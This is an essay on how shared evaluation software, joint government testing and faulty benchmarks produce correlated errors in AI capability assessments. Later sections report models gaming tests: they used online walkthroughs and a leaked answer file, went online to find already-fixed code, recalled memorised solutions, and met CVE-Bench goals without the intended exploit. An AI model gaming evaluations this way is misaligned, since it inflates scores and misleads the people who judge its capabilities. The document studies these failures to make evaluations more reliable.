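Apollo had run tens of thousands of samples on its own software before it tried Inspect for three months. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments for and against switching. Apollo's own framework was narrower and therefore more efficient. It also put more weight on type safety, a programming discipline that catches some mistakes before a program runs. With Inspect, Apollo would have less say over the design and would wait longer for new features. Apollo expected that moving its existing tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

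Apollo supported the move, arguing that every evaluator faces the same hard problems, such as building secure sandboxes, and that it is better to solve them once than in parallel. Converting its tests for partners who used other software had also been painful. The trial settled most of Apollo's doubts. Inspect could handle its existing work, and Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken months to build in-house. The maintainers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and they had many of the features Apollo requested ready the next morning.

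Apollo Research called Inspect a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on because each expects the others to make it. It encouraged other evaluators to switch too, since the benefits would grow with the number of users. More users also means that any one fault can affect more assessments, but Apollo did not list correlated error among the drawbacks. That is understandable for a single organisation, since Apollo's own tests may well have become more accurate. Losing a separate implementation mostly affects people who compare Apollo's findings with someone else's to find mistakes.

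### Three implementations of one benchmark

How much such a comparison can reveal became clear in 2023, before Inspect existed. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four possible answers. Users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, then its top model, scored much lower there than in the paper by LLaMA's developers. The company ran the same questions through three programs and published the results in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*:

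| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The programs differed in how they determined a model's answer. The original MMLU code, from a team at Berkeley, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. It accepted the most likely of the four, even if the model was more likely to write something else. HELM, from Stanford, required the model to produce the right letter. The Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and text. The prompts also differed slightly, such as in whether the word "Choices" came before the options.

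LLaMA-65B scored 15 percentage points lower under the Harness and fell behind Falcon-40B, which it had beaten by about 7 points under the other two methods. GPT-NeoX-20B, which was barely better than guessing on the original code, gained 7 points. Hugging Face did not say any one method was right. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original.

Hugging Face concluded that the field needs open, standard software because scores from different programs can't be compared. The problem remained a year later, when Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with standard prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction.

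But Hugging Face only investigated because two scores differed. If LLaMA's developers had also used the Harness, their paper would have reported about 49% as well, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to look. Standard software makes models comparable with one another, but standardisation also tends to eliminate the second implementations that test the software.

### METR's two frameworks

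METR had both for a while. It developed a framework called Vivaria in 2023, and moved to Inspect when it updated its time-horizon estimates in January 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. To see what the new software changed, METR estimated the horizons of five models in both frameworks on its original set of tasks. The table gives minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

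| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

The Vivaria intervals are the wrong test of whether the software made a difference, even though every Inspect estimate lies well inside the corresponding interval. They allow for how results might change with a different choice of tasks, but both frameworks ran the same tasks, so that part of the uncertainty largely cancels out in a comparison. METR itself pointed out that the intervals overstate how much results vary from run to run.

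METR therefore used a paired test, which compares the two frameworks' scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. According to METR, these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts, and Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit them a little better. So the comparison measured the effect of the scaffold as well as the framework's code.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, but the paired test found no significant difference. Both can be true because the old set had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so a few successes or failures on long tasks can greatly shift the estimate for a strong model. The increase could be noise or a real effect of the software, and five models are too few to tell which.

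METR then ran three of the models on its revised, larger set of tasks. The horizons in Vivaria and Inspect were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3, so the gap for o3 had disappeared. METR attributed most of the change in its published estimates to the revised tasks and random variation, and a relatively small share to the move to Inspect.

On the new estimates, the horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, o3's drop from 94 to 78 minutes equals around five weeks of progress, and GPT-4o's drop equals just under three months. An error of this size would seldom make a dangerous model look harmless, but it could matter for a model close to a threshold.

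The result is reassuring about ordinary differences between two competent frameworks, but less so about faults they share. METR used the same tasks in both, and when it revised the tasks it found errors in some of their scoring functions that changing frameworks would not have exposed. METR could also make the comparison only because it still had Vivaria, and an evaluator that has always used Inspect has nothing to compare it with.

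### A port that tested the wrong submission

CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, shows how a port can go wrong even when the core works as intended. Its 1,507 tasks are based on past flaws in 188 software projects. The agent has to write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw, and the scorer tests it on both the vulnerable and repaired programs.

On 3 April 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals' port of *CyberGym* fixed a bug that had made it test the wrong proof of concept. Their entry says "Results from previous versions are invalid" but does not give the size or direction of the error. If the port tested an input that did not work instead of one that did, a capable model would have looked incapable.

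The maintainers then reran all 1,507 tasks in May with GPT-4.1. The model triggered the intended flaw in 11.6% of them, while the original CyberGym paper reports 9.4% for the same model with its best agent. With this many tasks, the gap is about twice its standard error, so it may be partly chance. The set-ups also differed, since the port's agent had no internet access but had some security tools preinstalled. The corrected port is at least close to the original, and making the same comparison earlier might have revealed the bug.

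It is still unknown whether any published assessment relied on the faulty version, and the maintainers named none. The Future of Life Institute's comparison showed that at least one frontier developer uses CyberGym, but a developer can run the benchmark without the Inspect port. To know whether the correction affects a particular report, a reader would need the implementation's name and version number, not just the benchmark's name.

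### Scoring faults in the core

A bug in the port affected one benchmark, whereas a bug in a core scorer can affect every test that uses it. Between 20 July and 31 October 2026, Inspect went from version 0.3.249 to 0.3.287, or roughly one release every three days. Most of the fixes in the UK AISI changelog concern crashes, logs and connections to model providers, but some change scores:

| Date of fix | What the software did before | Effect on scores |
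|---|---|---|
| 8 August | The exact-match scorer ignored word order, so "world hello" matched "hello world" | Too high |
| 16 August | If a grader's final verdict was not one of the options, the scorer could use a grade mentioned earlier in its reasoning | Either way |
| 2 September | The scorer accepted the malformed verdict "CI" from a grader as correct | Too high |
| 16 September | The multiple-choice scorer rejected answer letters in bold or brackets | Too low |
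| 25 September | A word-overlap scorer miscounted repeated words | Either way |
| 29 September | Some model-graded tests used the wrong grader when one task ran on several models | Either way |
| 6 October | Two text scorers gave full marks when the target was empty after clean-up | Too high |
| 6 October | Simultaneous requests to different Hugging Face models could all go to the first model | Either way |

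Several of these faults would have had little effect on a test of dangerous capabilities. Exact-match and word-overlap scorers mostly suit questions with short answers, and the capture-the-flag example uses neither. AISI did not publish an estimate of how many results each fault changed.

The fault with answer letters is worrying because its effect depended on how a model formats its answers. Wherever testers used this scorer, a model that habitually puts its answer in bold would have lost marks for correct answers, unlike one that writes a plain letter. Several testers could then have agreed that the model that used bold knew less.

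The length of the list is weak evidence that Inspect is unreliable. Outsiders can't count the bugs in a private framework, and software with few users may have short release notes because few people are looking for bugs. Inspect's record establishes the second of the five premises, that errors exist in the shared component, but not how often those errors were large enough to change a decision.

### How far a fault travels and how quickly a fix follows

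Suppose every framework develops one serious fault a year. Four testers with private frameworks each take eight weeks to find and fix theirs. If they share one framework with many other users, someone finds the fault and the maintainers fix it within two weeks. A private framework is faulty about 15% of the time and the shared one about 4%, so each tester is better off sharing.

However, sharing a framework raises the chance that all four are wrong together. If the faults in private frameworks are unrelated, all four are faulty at once only 0.06% of the time. With a shared framework, this happens 4% of the time, nearly seventy times as often. Users and maintainers would have to find and repair the shared fault in about five hours to lower that to 0.06%.

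These numbers are invented, and assuming unrelated faults makes the private frameworks look better than they should, since Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes while working independently. Still, a fault in shared software could easily spoil the same finding in every assessment that uses it, which separate faults in four private frameworks would seldom do. Fixing faults quickly improves each assessment but does much less to restore the value of agreement between assessments.

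After fixing a fault in the software, testers also have to correct the results it affected. They can correct scoring errors without running the model again, by using the command in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* to apply a corrected scorer to an old log. Other faults change what the model does during the test. Until August 2026, for example, limits set for one evaluation could carry over to a later one that reused the same task in a program. If such a limit cut an agent's run short, the tester has to repeat the run, because rescoring cannot show what the agent would have done with more time. The May run of CyberGym took about eleven hours for a single model.

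Testers don't all upgrade at once. Two institutes that both use Inspect may run versions released several weeks apart, with different bugs. This makes their errors a little less correlated, but their scores harder to compare. Inspect Evals therefore gives each test a version number that goes up when a change could affect scores. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. In February 2026 its maintainers raised a time limit to six minutes per sample, so a newer model might score higher because it had longer to work. A tester can rerun the older model under the new version, or test the new model under the old version. Using the old version keeps the scores comparable, but it also keeps any bugs that the update fixed.

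Users can report suspected faults in the library and upload logs that demonstrate them, which the maintainers use to judge cause and severity. Only contributors with prior approval may submit changes to the code, so repairs depend on a small group. Release schedules leave that group little time. A shared fault that took two weeks to find and fix could affect most of a testing period as short as SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

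Upgrading evaluation software does not correct results that have already been published. The notice that invalidated the earlier CyberGym results is in the port's change history, where readers of an old assessment have no particular reason to look.

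## What governments found when they ran the same tests separately

METR could compare two frameworks because it happened to have both. Since 2024, government institutes have made similar comparisons with one another by testing the same models and publishing what they learned about testing methods. How much a second test can reveal depends on how much of the first it reuses.

### Three ways to repeat a test

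The simplest way to repeat a test is to rerun the first tester's code with the same tasks, prompts, settings and grader. If the scores differ, the cause is either chance or something outside the code, such as a hosting company that serves a compressed copy of the model. A rerun also catches mistakes in running the test or copying down the results. It can't expose a bug in the code, because both testers run the same code.

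A second tester can instead rebuild the test, keeping the benchmark's questions but writing new prompts and scoring code. The three versions of MMLU described earlier were rebuilds, and they gave one model scores 15 points apart. A rebuild can reveal that one tester's software misreads answers or cuts the model off too early. But any errors in the benchmark's answer key will affect both versions.

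Testers can also use different methods to study the same question. One institute might run the payroll exercise while another measures how much further novices get into a company's network with the model's help. Comparing the results can expose a faulty benchmark, or show that success on it means little in practice. However, the two methods measure somewhat different things, so different results don't prove that either tester made a mistake. And if both testers assume that the attacker has little skill, using two methods won't correct that assumption.

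### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the US institute (now CAISI) and its UK and Singapore counterparts rebuilt the same tests for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the international network was then called, published the results on 20 November. Its members knew that the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but they were more interested in learning about joint testing than in the model's scores.

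GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the US and Singapore even used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the US score was 96.4%. The institutes then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and had allowed different numbers of tokens for the reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% once they had corrected for this:

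| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

Either difference can turn a correct answer into a recorded failure. A tight token limit may stop the model before it reaches its answer, and the scoring software may take a number from the model's working instead of its final answer. In Singapore's first run, the model appeared to fail 10.1% of the problems, but this fell to 3.8% after the correction. The test had therefore caused about six in ten of the recorded failures.

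If all three institutes had started with Singapore's first settings, they would have agreed on a score of about 90%, when the true figure was nearer 96%, and nobody would have had a reason to compare logs. A fourth institute that reran the code would have made the wrong score look even more reliable. Because GSM8K is a well-known benchmark, someone might have noticed that published scores were higher. Institutes testing an unreleased model for a dangerous capability have few published scores to compare against, and a fault that lowered the model's score would make it look safer than it is.

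The institutes deliberately used different methods on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark that includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time tuning its instructions. Its F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives, was more than nine points higher than the UK institute's.

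Nobody had made a mistake this time. The highest score is the most useful for judging what a determined user could get out of the model, while a lower one may better describe what people see when they ask plainly. If all three had used basic instructions, they would have agreed on a score in the seventies and missed what better prompting could add. Among other things, the network suggested reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies.

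The third benchmark, MMMLU, covers fourteen languages, and only the US institute ran it. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The US institute gave its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language, which could account for part of the gap. Without a second set of results, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the test rather than the model.

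The pilot could also have measured how much the choice of software affects scores. According to the network, its members tested the model on two platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, "to facilitate conversation on enhancing the interoperability of testing toolkits". Moonshot is an open-source toolkit that Singapore's institute used in later exercises. The network published only that one sentence about the comparison and gave no separate scores for the two platforms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Singapore's low first score came from Moonshot's defaults or from choices the institute's staff made.

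### Agreeing on the method first

The network settled more of the method in advance for its second exercise, published in February 2025. Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third AI model graded whether each response was acceptable. People from the participating institutes then graded the responses in the languages they knew, and their grades took precedence over the model's.

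Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that on average 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. They don't say which model is which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings and slightly different hosting. The reruns could show whether hosting affected the results, but not whether the AI grader was accurate. Human reviewers checked the grader's judgments and disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed with 5% or less. In the most common disagreement, the grader had accepted a response that opened with a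 warning and then gave harmful information.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages before the human review. One AI grader had produced all of them, so their similarity was poor evidence that they were right. The human verdicts were also an imperfect standard, because most languages had only a few reviewers and some changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. The percentages therefore measure disagreement between the reviewers and the AI grader, not the grader's error rate.

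Human review also exposed a problem with the questions. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired at the start of 2016. A prompt meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in *The Waste Land* therefore no longer tested for harmful behaviour. Rerunning the prompt in another country would have produced another score without revealing that the question was invalid.

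In the same exercise, the UK institute tested Mistral Large on Cybench and on a cyber benchmark from France. It ran both on its own, using Inspect, with 800 attempts on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The network had fixed the prompts beforehand and found that this sped up the review and made answers easier to compare across languages. This was a sensible way to save effort after the long search for the cause of the GSM8K gap. But with only one institute running one set-up, there could be no conflicting results like those that had exposed the fault in the pilot.

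### Agents, two AI graders and three institutes

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is its full report. In one half, led by Singapore, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. To pass, a model had to refuse a harmful request, ignore a malicious instruction planted in a file, or finish an innocent task without doing harm. Human reviewers judged that the larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%.

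This time two AI models graded the agents' work alongside the humans. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 23%. The other disagreed on 23% to 41%, with an average of about 28%. These rates are higher than in the multilingual exercise, but the models, tasks and languages had also changed, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

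For most languages, both AI graders were more lenient than the human reviewers. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the graders judged the request innocent. An institute that used either grader alone would usually have thought the agents safer than the human reviewers did. Using both would have helped less than one might expect from two graders, because they tended to err in the same direction. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the humans.

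The UK institute led the other half, on cyber abilities. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms. The three tested two open models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier challenges. They started from a common set-up that included CAISI's implementation of Cybench, although the United States did not take part. Each institute then varied different settings to see what changed.

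Most changes to the test setup made very little difference. Removing a tool or rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the performance of only one model. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. In one baseline, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. If two institutes had each chosen a different one of these benchmarks, they could have given very different accounts of the same model without either making an error.

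These results are a reason not to read too much into the pilot, where small differences in method moved the score by several points. Only some settings matter, and testers may not know beforehand which ones. Seah and colleagues also warn that they tried only two models and a few variations, so the findings may not carry over to stronger systems. A limit of 2.5 million tokens was generous for Models E and F, but if every institute adopted it as a standard, all of them might underestimate a model that could make good use of more.

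The analysts found several faults by searching and reading the transcripts. The instructions for one Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task in all ten attempts, apparently because the sandbox could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. These problems did not cause all of those failures, since the models could often have solved the task another way. Rerunning the task with the wrong file name would have reproduced the fault and given matching scores, so comparing scores would not have revealed it. Reading transcripts can reveal a shared fault even when scores agree, if evaluators take the time to do it.

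According to the report's detailed analysis, Model E did worse as the temperature rose, while Model F was largely unaffected. The report's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models, and so does the shorter account in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. None of the nine governments and offices that took part caught the mistake, but they may not all have checked every sentence.

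The network does not appear to have run a fourth joint exercise. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the network took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. Its latest news, in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is about written guidance, with more to follow on testing agents.

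### Whether a joint test is one check or two

Outside the network's exercises, the US and UK institutes tested two commercial models together in late 2024. AISI lists joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The two institutes described their work on o1 as independent tests, but published it in a single report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). It contains enough detail to see where the tests were separate:

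| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release o1 | Pre-release o1 |
| Agent | Simple loop: prompt, command, result | The same kind of loop |
| Cyber tasks | The 40 public challenges of Cybench | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Biology | LAB-Bench, a public benchmark | No separate evaluation |
| AI development | MLAgentBench, a public benchmark | Other agent tasks |

There was only one check in biology, although the report carried both institutes' names. The cyber tests were closer to two separate checks because the institutes used largely different tasks. But the US institute had modified Cybench to run on Inspect, its partner's framework, and had fixed bugs in some of the challenges.

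The US cyber tests showed o1 ahead of the best earlier model, but the UK tests did not. The US institute found that o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it tried. In the UK tests, o1 solved 79% of the tasks at the level of a technically skilled non-expert, while the best earlier model solved 90%. At the next level up, both solved 46%.

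In the US test, o1 led by 18 challenges to 14 out of 40, and each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. That result alone is weak evidence that o1 was a step forward in cyber ability. The UK results make it more likely that the lead was due to chance or to the particular challenges in Cybench. If the UK institute had rerun Cybench instead, it might well have found o1 ahead again, since many of the same challenges would have favoured it.

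Both institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff at both adjusted their agents to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. Because the institutes tested the same version, these problems could have hidden a dangerous ability in both sets of tests.

A joint test can therefore count as two checks for a badly chosen task but only one for a defective copy of the model. A single count of checks for the whole report will be wrong for at least some of the errors readers care about.

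### Common methods and the value of a warning

The network has moved towards common methods. In February 2026 its members published points of consensus on automated tests (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). Their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), followed in July. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests, and mostly leaves agents to other documents. It recommends always keeping scoring comparable by using the same criteria and graders, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the goal is to find the most a model can do.

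There is a good case for using a common method, as the conflicting MMLU scores showed. A fault in the method will often affect two models about equally, so the comparison between them can still be valid. But the fault does not cancel out when evaluators are judging whether one model has crossed a danger threshold.

In the pilot, one of the two causes of the GSM8K gap was a difference in how the institutes extracted answers, which is part of scoring. If they had agreed on a scoring method beforehand, they would have removed that difference even if the method was wrong. The guidance offers some protection against such shared errors. NAAIMES tells evaluators to check automated grading against human judgements on a sample of answers, and recommends varied test questions so that quirks they have in common do less damage. It also suggests comparing results with others' scores on the same benchmark,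 which works best when the others wrote their own implementation.

Disagreement between test results is of little use to a regulator who can't find out what caused it. If the three institutes had handed over only their first GSM8K scores of 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4%, a regulator who averaged them would have got 93.7%, which is lower than all three final scores. The regulator might instead have picked the middle score, or let the developer quote whichever one suited it. Many gaps also resemble the one on SQuAD2.0, where the testers made different but defensible choices, so a regulator can't treat every gap as a sign of a problem.

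Suppose, for illustration, that three institutes run the same test and each has a one-in-five chance of choosing a setting that spoils its score. If they share one set-up, comparing their scores won't reveal a bad setting. If they work separately and their faults are unrelated, in 48% of cases some scores will be wrong and others right, so the scores should differ. But each institute's own score will still be wrong 20% of the time unless someone investigates the difference and corrects the error.

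The institutes got both benefits in the pilot because they ran the tests separately, compared the results and found the cause of the differences before aligning their methods. When institutes align first, as the network did for the later cyber tests, they avoid the work of an investigation but lose the warning that differing results provide. Aligning first is reasonable for a routine comparison of models. The case for at least one separately built test is much stronger when a finding could decide whether a model is released, though institutes would still need rules for keeping the two teams apart.

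The three institutes investigated in weekly meetings over about two months, using an open model and public questions that they could discuss freely. Pre-release testing is faster and more secretive. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and a log from a biology or cyber test may contain information that an institute can't safely share. After the network's San Diego meeting, AISI noted that members have not settled how much evaluators should share in such cases. If two institutes can't exchange code and transcripts, they may discover that their results conflict but have no way to find out which is wrong.

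## Common benchmarks and the errors they pass on

Two institutes that write their own prompts and scoring code may still take their questions from the same benchmark. It can pass on four kinds of fault to both:

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Can it hide a danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong question or answer key | Lowers it, because the grader rejects correct answers | Yes |
| Loophole in the scoring | Raises it, because the model gets credit without doing the task | Seldom; a false alarm is more likely |
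| Answer available to the model | Raises it, because the model copies or remembers the solution | Seldom; a false alarm is more likely |
| Wrong assumption about what the score means | None | Yes, if assessors take a low score as proof of safety |

Faults that lower scores matter most for safety. Suppose developers treat a score under 50% as a sign that a model lacks some dangerous ability. A model that can do 60% of the tasks will score 45% if correct answers are marked wrong on a quarter of the tasks, easy and hard alike. Every tester who uses the benchmark will then wrongly judge that the model lacks the ability.

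Faults that raise scores can lead to unnecessary restrictions and may make readers take later warnings less seriously. They can also hide a danger when testers compare a model with its predecessor. If last year's model scored 45% by cheating and would otherwise have scored 30%, a new model that scores 45% without cheating will seem to have made no progress.

### Wrong questions and answer keys

SWE-bench is a set of real bug reports from public software projects. A model has to repair the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to report scores on it with most major releases. OpenAI also tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, so errors in the benchmark could affect safety decisions.

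The reviewers missed many faults in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description didn't give, such as the exact name of a new function. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had various faults.

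The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%) are faulty. If no model could solve those 82 except through luck or prior exposure to the answer, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Part of the reason for this apparent slowdown in AI progress may be that models were running out of valid problems to solve.

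OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and classed 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

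Some of the broken tasks make models look better than they are. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The AI agents found this in only 4.1%. The best models had scored 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests would explain some of those passes, and remembered solutions or lucky guesses could explain others.

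Outsiders had also found problems with SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark before OpenAI's audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

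*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, validated its set-up by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark. The match was good evidence that CAIS was running the benchmark correctly, but no evidence that the tasks were sound. A reader who counted the two results as separate measurements of coding ability would have trusted them too much.

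Expert authorship doesn't prevent such faults either. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

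| Benchmark | Items in the full set | Faulty items found | Share of the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82, among 138 audited | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 200 (AI agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |

These percentages don't measure how far any score was off. Some faults affect only a few answers, and a wrong answer key doesn't lower the score of a model that couldn't have solved the problem anyway. Correcting FrontierMath raised all the models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, according to posts by Epoch AI collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version therefore ranked models reasonably well but was a poor measure of how good each one was at mathematics, which assessors need to know when they compare a model with a danger threshold.

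Strong models can help find faulty questions. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that a grader had been rejecting correct solutions to one of the hardest problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five models, or settings of the same model, that had solved the problem and got no credit. It also describes a public problem with a misprint, which several models had answered correctly as printed. When different models keep giving the same "wrong" answer, testers have reason to recheck the answer key. But models that learned from the same texts can also share a mistake, so someone still has to work through the problem.

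### Answers within the model's reach

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and contestants have posted walkthroughs of many of them online. CAISI searched its logs and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved challenges using walkthroughs, one for o3, and none for the other models it checked. The share of affected logs, at least 0.3%, is too small to have changed CAISI's overall results much. It could still matter for a single model, because only GPT-5 and o3, the newer and more capable models, succeeded in using walkthroughs.

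CAISI also found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution in a configuration file accidentally left where they could read it. CAISI does not say where the file came from. It could have come from the original benchmark, a version that several testers shared, or CAISI's own set-up.

Some circumstantial evidence supports a shared version. The example in Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation* keeps the solution in the same file as the task's settings, and the public port described in Inspect Evals' *Cybench* uses Inspect Cyber. If such a file were in the sandbox, an agent could read the answer. The port's change history contains no record of a leak, but it begins in February 2026, several months after CAISI published its findings, so it wouldn't show an earlier repair. A link between the port and CAISI's file is therefore possible but not established.

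CAISI's own version of Cybench could also have spread the fault. In the 2025 joint exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office started from a set-up that included that version. If it already contained the file, the same answer may have been available in all three tests. To find out, someone would have to compare the copies each institute ran.

Testers can configure the same benchmark differently, and some configurations can also give models access to answers. CAISI had allowed internet access for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to find a newer version of the code in which the maintainers had already fixed the bug. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that other evaluators were running the benchmark offline. CAISI learned this from their published transcripts because the benchmark's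 documentation did not state a clear preference on internet access. It now runs coding tests offline and limits cyber tests to software installation and a list of approved websites.

The effect can be larger than in CAISI's logs. CAISI cites another evaluator, Scale AI, which found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked their access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored.

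Taking a sandbox offline doesn't help if the answers were in the model's training data. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem, trying different approaches over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a detail from later release notes that was missing from the description but needed to pass the hidden tests.

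Wrong test cases had therefore been lowering scores on this benchmark while remembered answers raised them. The two errors may partly cancel out in an average, but the average is then a poor measure of how well a model would do on new code. Every tester who used the public problems got results with both errors, whatever software they ran.

### Loopholes in the scoring

CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. The grader checks only for the effect, such as whether the target server has stopped responding. In CAISI's logs, Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o each produced the required effect on some tasks without using the intended flaw. Several of them did so on the same few of the 15 tasks. This suggests that the tasks themselves are faulty, in which case any other institute that used them would have the same problem.

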